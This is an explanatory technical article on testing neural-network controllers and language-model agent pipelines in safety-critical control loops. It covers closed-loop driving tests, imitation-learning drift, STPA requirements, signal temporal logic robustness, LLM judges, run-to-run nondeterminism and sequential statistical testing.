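# Testing learned controllers and agent pipelines in safety-critical control loops

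## What are learned controllers and agent pipelines, and why must they be tested in the loop?

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a controller reads the state of a physical system, issues a command, and reads the resulting state. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a car, a reactor vessel or a robot arm. For most of the history of automatic control, people wrote the controller by hand, as an equation or a set of rules. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its mapping from measurements to commands by fitting data or by trial and error. More recently, engineers have begun to put agent pipelines in the loop, which combine language models with tools, memory and checking steps to choose an action.

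Learned controllers and agent pipelines are moving into safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Its examples include flight control, ventilators, reactor shutdown and adaptive cruise control.

The running example is cruise control in which a car must keep its distance from the car ahead. Sensors measure the gap and the speeds, the controller turns those measurements into a command to brake or accelerate by some amount, and the actuators (engine and brakes) carry it out. The gap changes, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats. The control period is the time between commands. At 30 metres per second, with a control period of a tenth of a second, the car covers 3 metres between commands.

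This is a loop because the command at one step affects the measurement at the next. A program that labels photographs has no such feedback, so mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one.

### A fast controller and a slow supervisor

In the car, a learned controller replaces the hand-written equation. It takes in measurements or camera images and outputs a command every fraction of a second. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on verifying autonomous machines, treats networks that act as feedback controllers as a separate class, whose specifications concern the states of the plant. For the car, this means that the gap must stay wide enough, and the exact value of each command matters less.

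*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveyed agent pipelines and found a common pattern in which a conventional controller runs the inner loop at millisecond rates, while a language model resets the controller's targets, limits or gains every few seconds or minutes. The controller keeps its last settings between calls. The survey describes the model's weaknesses in control engineering terms. A slow answer acts as a delay, a failed call leaves stale settings in place, and a plausible but wrong answer acts as a disturbance to the plant. The delay alone rules out many uses, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres while a model spends ten seconds on its answer.

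Chemical plants allow more time for each decision, in this case tens of seconds. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that helps a process plant recover when equipment breaks. Its agents monitor the plant, plan a recovery and propose an action. A separate validator then checks the proposal against the plant's rules or tries it on a simulated copy of the plant. If the validator rejects the proposal, the reason goes back to the language model, which tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, control passes to an engineered fallback designed to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition that it can hold with acceptable risk.

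Some researchers have gone further and let the model act directly. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes work in which a language model picked the thermostat or fan setting at every time step. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), agents with checking and retry steps held a temperature against disturbances nearly as well as classical methods, though only in structured benchmarks.

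A pipeline that acts slowly is still part of the control loop. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a distillation column supervisor that acts every five to fifteen minutes, and warns that a pair of targets can look reasonable and still be unsafe for the plant a few cycles later. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature target that may be allowed but that the plant cannot reach because the cooling is already at full power. An engineer who read only the proposal would probably approve it.

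### Requirements, faults and failures

People often confuse verification and validation of such systems. Verification means checking whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether the requirements, models and tests fit the real use. The National Academies describe the distinction as whether the system "is built correctly" and whether it was the right system to build.

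Suppose the car must always keep a gap of at least 5 metres. Ten thousand simulated drives that meet this requirement count towards verification. Validation has to establish whether 5 metres is enough on a wet road and whether the simulated brakes behave like real ones, and more drives in the same simulator will not establish either.

A fault is a defect or error somewhere in the system, such as a radar that reads half a metre too long, while a failure occurs when the loop breaks a requirement. If the car keeps 30 metres from the one ahead, the faulty radar may never cause a failure. The loop can also fail when every part works as designed. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers these risks, which arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

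### The same error in two plants

A natural way to test a controller is to feed it many separate inputs and measure how far each output is from the right one. A one-line model shows why the result does not settle safety. Let x(k) be the deviation from the intended gap at step k, in metres, and let

x(k+1) = a x(k) + e.

Here e is the error the controller adds at each step, and a is the fraction of the deviation that remains at the next step, after the plant has responded and the controller has made its usual correction. In this example, e = 0.1 and the deviation starts at zero.

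With a = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the deviation and adds 0.1, so the deviation settles at 1.0, where the two balance. With a = 1.1, each step increases the deviation by a tenth and adds 0.1, so it grows without limit as x(k) = 1.1^k − 1.

| Steps | Deviation with a = 0.9 | Deviation with a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 |

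If the requirement allows a deviation of up to 2 metres, the a = 0.9 loop always meets it, but the a = 1.1 loop violates it at step 12, a little over one second in at ten commands a second. The controller's error is 0.1 on every input in both loops, so testing its outputs alone would not distinguish the loop that meets the requirement from the one that doesn't.

Real loops have many state variables, and whether they damp or amplify an error can change with speed, load or weather. The National Academies list controller stability as an open problem because controllers found by trial-and-error learning can be very effective for complicated plants but may also become unstable and crash.

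### Errors that lead out of the training data

So far we have held the error e fixed, but in a learned controller its size usually depends on whether the training data included states like the current one.

Many driving networks learn by imitation, from recordings of a human expert. Those recordings contain the states that the expert reached, mostly near the middle of the lane and at sensible distances. A small error puts the car slightly off that line, where the data are thinner and the next error is likely to be larger. The scalar example can absorb this with one change. Keep the well-behaved plant, a = 0.9, but let the error grow by 0.2 for every metre of deviation. Then

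x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.1 + 0.2 x(k) = 1.1 x(k) + 0.1,

and the safe loop has become the runaway one. A test on the expert's own states, where the deviation is zero, would still report an error of 0.1.

The standard bound, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), is that a controller that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the bound is 10 mistakes per run, whereas multiplying ε by T gives only 0.1. In the paper's remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learned controller drives, the expert supplies the right commands for the states it reached, and the controller is trained again with those examples added to the data.

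That bound counts discrete mistakes. For continuous commands such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from expert recordings can have an error in operation exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's states. This can happen even when the plant damps out disturbances by itself. In a simulation built to be hard, applying no control did better in the long run than any of the learned controllers tried. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time fared better, and plain imitation also does better when the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's path. But if the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth.

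*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the two quantities on-expert error and trajectory error. Testing single outputs measures only on-expert error.

### How large the gap is in practice

These theorems cover the worst case, which may be rare. Driving research has the best measurements of what happens in practice because it uses both open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test gives the model one recorded moment and scores the plan it produces, while a closed-loop test lets the model drive.

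*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring a model's plans with having the model drive, using ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a 4-second plan from one recorded moment, four leading models' turn plans succeeded 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. When the same models drove turns in three photorealistic simulators built from real driving logs, they passed 9–68% of the time under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

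Small heading errors caused many of the failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Each model's failures were always on one side, but the side differed between models. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error fixed about half of the failed turns, though the typical correction was under 2 degrees. Rotating the plans by the same amount in a random direction fixed almost none.

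The drift out of the training data has also been measured directly. Inside junctions, one model's plan left a 1-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from positions the human driver had reached, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by its own driving.

Some of the gap may come from the simulators rather than from feedback. Models that had a "home" simulator, one their developers trained or reported on, passed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. Gao and colleagues checked for inaccurate routes, infrequent replanning and flaws in the rendered images, but none of these accounted for the failures. In a training experiment, they started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Further training on driving logs raised that to 51%, and DAgger in the loop raised it to 76%.

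The two kinds of test can disagree for reasons other than drift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise a valid plan only because the human chose a different one, and that the other road users in a recording typically do not react to the model's actions.

A developer who relies on open-loop scores can therefore release a worse controller. *ContinualDrive* (2026) reports on 12 updated versions of one learned planner. Two release checks, each based on open-loop error, approved 6 versions each, for a total of 7 different versions. All 7 scored lower than the original planner in closed loop, although only 3 were lower by more than the noise in the experiment.

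Single-plan scores have improved, though. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results across benchmarks. Plain distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving over seven methods, which is well within chance. NAVSIM's score, which checks for collisions and for leaving the road, reached 0.90 over eight methods. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a good open-loop test can sort better drivers from worse ones with little computation. It does not show how safe any of them is. The method with the highest NAVSIM score of the eight, 93.5, finished only 60% of its closed-loop routes without an infraction.

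### Four difficulties

Testing the whole loop is the obvious answer, and it runs into four difficulties.

Requirements can be hard to write in terms a program can check. A minimum gap is easy to state, but the National Academies ask how anyone would specify that there is a car in an image. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robot that should be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

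One successful run is weak evidence that an agent pipeline or learned controller will succeed again, because its behaviour can vary. Du and Chan note that identical prompts can give different outputs, and Vyas and colleagues add that a provider may change a cloud-hosted model without notice. Learned controllers can be sensitive to small changes in starting position. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, most models gave mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starting positions and failing from others a few degrees or half a metre away.

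The failures that matter most may be too rare to observe. The National Academies contrast a 5% error rate, which is excellent for image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that designers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the two figures count different things. Still, a million test runs would probably show no failures whether the true failure rate were one in a billion or one in ten million.

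The test environment also differs from the plant. Testers can't cause crashes on public roads to find failures, so most of the searching happens in simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris whose requirements appeared satisfied in simulation until tests on physical hardware exposed its limits. Results also vary between simulators, and the model that passed 68% of the turns in one of Gao and colleagues' three simulators passed 9% in another.

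## What must a test of a control loop measure?

A closed-loop run records the plant's states over time. To judge whether the run passed or failed, engineers must first write down what the plant must never do, or must do by a certain time, in a form that a program can check. They usually derive these requirements by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent.

### From a harm to a requirement

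The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method for doing this, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a city is not, because the designers can't control the wind. For a car, getting too close to something is a hazard. Brake failure is one possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who starts from brake failure may overlook the other causes. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, which in this case is that the car must keep its distance.

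The analyst then asks how each of the controller's commands could cause the hazard. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015) does this for an adaptive cruise controller. The loss is a collision with the car ahead, and one of the hazards is unintended acceleration when that car is too close. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or out of order, or applies it for too long or too briefly.

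Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into park. For the cruise controller's acceleration command, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues counted 72 combinations of distance, speed, brake status and mode. They cut these to 6 by sampling pairs of values and dropping cases that the controller's rules exclude.

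The last step, from a sentence to a formula, is easy to get wrong. One requirement in the paper concerns when the controller should not accelerate. The formula printed for it requires the controller to accelerate whenever the car is in cruise mode, below its set speed, with the brake off and a gap larger than the safe distance. It does not forbid acceleration when the gap is too small, so a controller that accelerated all the time would satisfy it. A model checker, which explores every state of a model, found no violation of any requirement. But Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had built the model from those same requirements, as they explain, so the check could not reveal a formula that misses its hazard.

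A neural network that maps measurements straight to motor commands adds a difficulty, because it has no separate "avoid the obstacle" command to analyse. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, addressed this by dividing a simulated delivery drone's mission into phases and treating obstacle avoidance as the command for one of them. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 runs past a single tree in still air, it had a 100% success rate but still broke the minimum separation, because the success rate measured only whether it reached the other side.

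### Always, eventually and by how much

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. The simplest conditions compare a quantity with a threshold, for example "the gap is at least 5 metres". "Always" means the condition holds at every moment of a stated interval, and "eventually" means it holds at at least one moment in that interval.

STL also gives each run a robustness value, a signed number that measures how far the run was from the opposite verdict. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules for computing this value for single conditions and their combinations. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) give the rules for temporal operators in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*.

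| Condition | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| v is at least c | v − c |
| v is at most c | c − v |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the interval |

A positive value means that the run met the requirement and a negative value that it broke it. Zero leaves the verdict open.

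Suppose a reactor must always stay below 90 °C and must eventually, within ten minutes, be between 70 and 80 °C. In one run it climbs to 93 °C and then settles at 75 °C. The "eventually" part has a value of +5, because 75 is 5 degrees inside both limits. The "always" part has a value of −3, and since "and" takes the smaller of the two, the run fails by 3 degrees. The +5 doesn't show that the temperature stayed in range, because passing through 75 °C once on the way up would have given the same value. An engineer who wants the temperature to stay in range has to write "eventually always".

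If a requirement combines a gap in metres with an acceleration limit in metres per second squared, its score is the smaller of the two margins, even though they are not comparable. Engineers have to scale each margin first, and the scaling they choose affects which runs look closest to failure.

### The cruise control benchmark

The cruise control car has a standard test. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it as one of 12 benchmarks in a yearly competition for tools that verify neural-network control loops. A small network controls the following car. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and their relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly brakes, with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. For the next 5 seconds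 the requirement is

always: gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 v,

where v is the following car's speed in metres per second and the gap is in metres. At any moment the robustness value of the inner condition is the gap minus 10 minus 1.4 v.

In the benchmark's starting states, the lead car is 90 to 110 metres along the road, and the following car is 10 to 11 metres along it, travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The worst start combines the smallest gap, 90 − 11 = 79 metres, with the following car's highest speed. The required gap is then 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres, which leaves a margin of 26.72 metres.

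That number applies only to the first moment. The result for the whole run is the smallest margin at any moment, because a car that gets too close has reached the hazard however well it drove before and after. A run with a margin of 30 metres for 4.9 seconds and −1 metre for the last tenth of a second breaks the requirement, even though its average margin is over 29 metres.

To see what the requirement demands of a controller, suppose the following car ignores the braking and holds 30.2 metres per second, while the lead car starts at 32, its lowest allowed speed. The benchmark's equations then give these margins.

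| Seconds after braking starts | Margin (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | −4 |

The margin rises at first because the lead car starts out faster. It is still about 15 metres when the test ends at 5 seconds, so a controller that did not respond to the braking would pass, though it would break the requirement about a second and a half later. CORA, one of the competing tools, proved that the benchmark's network meets the requirement from every start in the range, but meeting it for 5 seconds does not show that the network responds to braking.

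A negative value means the requirement has failed, which can happen without a crash. At 7 seconds the requirement fails with the cars still 48 metres apart, because it includes a reserve for what may happen next. The size of the value is useful in testing because a program can search for the starting states that make the value lowest.

### When no single command is correct

The gap formula is a test oracle, meaning a rule, program or person that decides whether a run was acceptable. An oracle for individual commands is harder to find. With 79 metres of clear road, gentle braking and slightly harder braking could both be fine, so a tester has no single right command to compare with the output. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, considers it acute for language-model agents, which often have a range of acceptable behaviours.

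A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related, which is called a metamorphic relation. If the tester mirrors a road scene left to right, the steering command should keep its size and change its sign. If the gap to the car ahead widens and nothing else changes, the cruise controller should not brake harder. A mirror test would suit the driving models of Gao and colleagues, whose failures after a small rotation always fell on one side.

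These relations are only partial oracles. A controller that steers the wrong way in both scenes passes the mirror test. A mirrored street also puts the traffic on the other side of the road, so a controller could fail the test for a good reason.

The plant's invariants and interlocks are also partial oracles. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state, such as a tank's level staying below its rim. An interlock is a rule that blocks a command in certain states, such as one that prevents a pump from starting while its outlet valve is shut. A program can check both at every step without knowing the best command.

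### Language models as judges

Some questions don't reduce to such checks, for example whether an agent's explanation to the operator matches what it did. Testers increasingly give these to another language model, which acts as the judge, and judges make mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) relates the failure rate a judge reports to the true one:

reported rate = f + (d − f) × true rate,

where d is the share of real failures that the judge detects and f is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags.

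If a system fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 runs is 0.99^299, or about 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean runs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the judge makes no mistakes. A judge that misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms would flag only 0.8% of this system's runs, so the chance of 299 clean verdicts rises to about 9%. With that judge, 299 clean verdicts support only a claim that the rate is below 1.25% at the same confidence, and the tester needs 373 to claim that it is below 1%.

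The judge's 20% miss rate is also an estimate. Suppose it came from ten human-labelled failures, of which the judge caught eight. A 95% interval for its detection rate then runs from about 44% to 97%, and at 44% the 299 runs support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 2.2%. The judge may also miss the same kind of failure every time, in which case more runs will not expose it.

False alarms distort the result in the other direction. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good runs, a loop with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail 5.75% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for both errors using cases that people have also labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for the small number of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small expert-labelled set with a much larger set that only the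 judge has labelled. The labelled cases must include failures to measure the judge's miss rate, but a fairly safe loop produces few. A formula is a better oracle than a judge when it can decide the question.

### The path as well as the end state

An agent pipeline that brings a reactor back to its normal temperature may have overheated it on the way or started a pump that should have stayed off, so its requirements have to cover the whole recovery. In *From Detection to Action*, the interlocks and operating limits must hold throughout the simulated recovery, and the validator also limits the recovery time, the overshoot, and how fast and how far the actuators move. The agents also have a time limit, after which the plant's safety system takes over.

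Requirements like these fit the same notation. The numbers here are only examples.

| Requirement | Condition on the run |
|---|---|
| Permitted commands | Always, the plant's current state allows the command |
| Rate limit | Always, the valve moves by at most 5% of its travel per second |
| Deadline | Eventually, within 10 minutes, the temperature is back in range and stays there |
| Duty to hand over | Always, if 60 seconds have passed without an approved plan, the safety system takes control within 5 seconds |

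The first row matters in practice. In a simulated mixing plant with a degraded pump, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two small models tested, switched on every actuator needed for the recovery. But it also started the degraded main pump, so 71 of its 184 activations violated the plan. It would have received a perfect score on a test that checked only for the required commands. The other model, GPT-4.1-mini, made no such error in 60 runs across all the faults.

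Deadlines need a margin measured in time. The robustness value can be the same +5 whether the reactor reaches 75 °C in the first minute or one second before the deadline. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes time robustness, which measures how far a run could shift in time before its verdict changed. This measure is often more useful for a slow supervisor, whose answers may arrive late.

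### What written requirements leave out

A test can only check for hazards that somebody has thought of. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues generated 197 test cases that covered 100% of their safety requirements, but that figure counts only the requirements they had listed. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every way to a loss. Their drone passed the tree in every run in still air, but in only 55% of runs in a wind of 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. If nobody had thought of wind, the tests would have shown only the 100% success rate. They judged the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, which seems generous, given that its success rate there was 95% and it had already broken the separation requirement in still air.

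A controller can also meet a requirement and still behave badly. A car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway keeps a large gap to the car ahead, but the benchmark's formula doesn't cover the car behind. Training that rewarded only the robustness value would favour such a controller, since stopping increases the margin. The engineer can add requirements that the car eventually return to its set speed when the road is clear, and that it never brake harder than some limit unless this is needed to keep the gap. These additions only rule out behaviours that somebody has noticed, which is a good reason to watch some of the runs that passed, starting with those that have the highest robustness values.

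## How can a system that behaves differently on each run pass or fail?

A single run clearly passes or fails a requirement written as a formula, but the next run of the same scenario may get the opposite verdict. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A tester who saw only one of those runs could have misjudged the agent badly. The verdict therefore has to cover many runs, and the number needed depends partly on what makes them differ.

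### Why identical tests give different results

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same answer.

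A language model that always picks the most probable token often still gives different answers to the same input, because computers round their numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, so a plant supervisor's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the next word changes from "eggs" to "butter", and the model continues from there. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that varying server load, and therefore batch size, is the main cause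 of this variation in nearly all hosted models.

Several methods can reduce or remove this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size at temperature zero. Answers varied across the combinations with the common 16-bit number format BF16, but using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes routines that give identical outputs regardless of the batch. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a fix with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the response time in small batches but does not guarantee identical outputs. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't choose any of these methods.

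In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software-repair agents in twelve configurations, ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst attempts at the full set. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different plans.

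A control loop can behave differently from run to run even when its controller is deterministic. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers through a simulated world. Most of the variation came from the platform around the network: the physics engine, the scheduling of events, the time the network took to compute, and delays in the messages between programs. If a command arrives a few milliseconds late, the robot has already moved. The paper cites a study of driving simulators in which 4–68% of the generated tests, depending on the configuration, gave varying results when repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, between runs with the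 same starting conditions and events.

Physical sensors add noise, and an agent's tools may respond late or time out. Vyas and colleagues warn that the provider may also replace the model without notice.

### What a fixed seed does for a test

Programs produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Testers often fix the seed so that a test gives the same result each time, but this removes only some of the variation.

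| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes, if the provider supports seeds and the model is unchanged |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | No |
| Timing of tools, messages and computation | No |
| Sensor noise | Yes in simulation, no on hardware |
| Model updates | No |

When a fixed seed works, it makes the test repeatable but not representative. Suppose the cruise controller breaks its gap requirement on 5% of radar-noise sequences. A test with one fixed seed uses only one sequence, and there is a 95% chance that the controller passes on it. If it does, it will pass every repeat, so a thousand repeats give the tester no more information about other sequences than the first run did.

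Lowering the temperature has a similar drawback because it can change the system under test. With one of the two agent programs that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who chose zero to make runs repeatable would have measured the agent in a configuration that nobody intended to use.

It is better to use a new seed for every run and record it, so that testers can replay a failure. Where timing makes exact replay impossible, Valle and colleagues shortened a failing test piece by piece and repeated the shorter versions to check statistically that the same failure still occurred. The shorter versions often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original because they left out parts of the run that only added random variation.

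### More runs or more scenarios?

Runs differ from one another within a scenario, and scenarios also differ in how hard they are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two for tests of language models, and the same formula applies to control loops. If a tester draws N scenarios at random from the operating domain and runs each one K times, the variance of the average success rate is

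(B + W/K) / N,

where B is the variance between scenarios in their true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs of the same scenarios shrink only the W term.

Two hypothetical controllers both fail 10% of the time. The brittle one fails every run in a tenth of all scenarios and never fails in the others, so the variance between scenarios is B = 0.09 and the variance within them is W = 0. The erratic one fails one run in ten in every scenario, so B = 0 and W = 0.09. A tester runs each controller 1,000 times, with 50 runs in each of 20 scenarios. The standard error of the measured success rate is about 1 percentage point for the erratic controller but 6.7 points for the brittle one, because its repeat runs of a scenario always give the same result and the tester in effect has only 20 results. There is a 12% chance that the brittle controller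 passes all 20 scenarios and gets a perfect record.

If a tester does not know whether a controller is brittle or erratic, running new scenarios is a safer use of the test budget than repeating old ones. The tester still needs a few repeats to tell which kind it is. The distinction matters because engineers can find the scenarios in which a brittle controller fails and keep it out of them, while an erratic controller may fail in any scenario.

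It is easier to test whether an updated controller is worse than the old one, because both can drive the same scenarios and the differences in difficulty largely cancel. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 164 programming problems. If each model answers once and the tester ignores that the problems are the same, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the tester compares the models problem by problem and averages over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

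### A claim about a failure rate

The 299 clean runs discussed earlier, which support a failure rate below 1%, are one case of a general rule. Suppose a loop fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the largest p that would still give such a clean record at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

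If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester rules it out with 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
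|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The data are still usable after one failure, but the 3 in 3/n rises to about 4.7, so claiming a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs.

The verdict now includes a confidence level, an upper bound on the failure rate, and the number of runs, for example "with 95% confidence, the car breaks its gap requirement in fewer than 0.1% of runs, based on 3,000 runs without a failure". It also needs a description of how the tester chose the runs. If the 3,000 runs were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the controller is the brittle kind, they count as only 30 results and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%.

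### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

Three thousand runs may be too many for a physical rig or an expensive agent. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test often needs fewer, because the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough to pass or fail the system. Before starting, the tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the tolerable chances of failing a system with the first rate and passing a system with the second. Here the acceptable rate is 0.001, the unacceptable rate is 0.01, and both error chances are 5%.

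After each run, the tester divides the probability of that result at the unacceptable failure rate by its probability at the acceptable rate. The ratio is 10 for a failure (0.01/0.001) and slightly below 1 for a success (0.99/0.999). The tester adds up the logarithms of these ratios, so each failure adds 2.303 to the score and each success subtracts 0.00905. The limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The tester accepts the system if the score reaches the lower limit and rejects it if the score reaches the upper one.

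The tester accepts the system after 326 runs with no failures (2.944/0.00905, rounded up). One failure adds about 254 runs to that (2.303/0.00905). Two failures add 4.6 to the score, and each successful run subtracts 0.00905. If the second failure comes by run 185, the score is over the upper limit and the tester rejects the system. If it comes later, testing continues.

A sequential test takes about 400 runs on average when the system's true failure rate is one in a thousand. A fixed-size test with the same error limits takes about 630 runs and allows up to two failures.

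Acceptance after 326 clean runs shows that the failure rate is probably below 1%. It does not show that the rate is below 0.1%, since the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of only 0.9%. A system that fails once in 200 runs lies between the two chosen rates, where the test's error limits don't apply. The 5% limit also applies only to a single attempt. If a developer makes a trivial change after each rejection and restarts the count, a system at the unacceptable rate could have up to a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

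Robotics researchers have adapted sequential testing to compare two learned controllers. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) varies the number of trials with how hard the controllers are to tell apart, so few are needed when one is clearly better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach from success and failure to more informative scores. Robustness values would suit this well, because a pass rate counts a run that exceeded the required gap by half a metre the same as one that exceeded it by 30 metres.

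### Too little evidence to decide

If the budget in Wald's example runs out after 300 clean runs, the score is between the limits and the tester can neither accept nor reject. Bhardwaj makes this a formal third verdict, "inconclusive". His rule compares a 95% confidence interval for the success rate with a required rate. The system passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

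In his worked example, the agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs, and its observed success rate is 90% at every sample size. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just over 85%, and the agent passes. A test with only "pass" and "fail" verdicts would have passed the agent after 50 runs because the observed rate was already above 85%. In a safety case, "inconclusive" has to block release just as "fail" does, but the engineer needs more runs or a weaker claim rather than a repair.

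Bhardwaj tried the method in his own tool, AgentAssay, with 7,605 trials on five models. The tasks covered online shopping, customer support and writing code. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 in a fixed test. This reduction is less impressive than it sounds because every agent passed every run, and with no failures the sequential test always stops at its earliest possible point.

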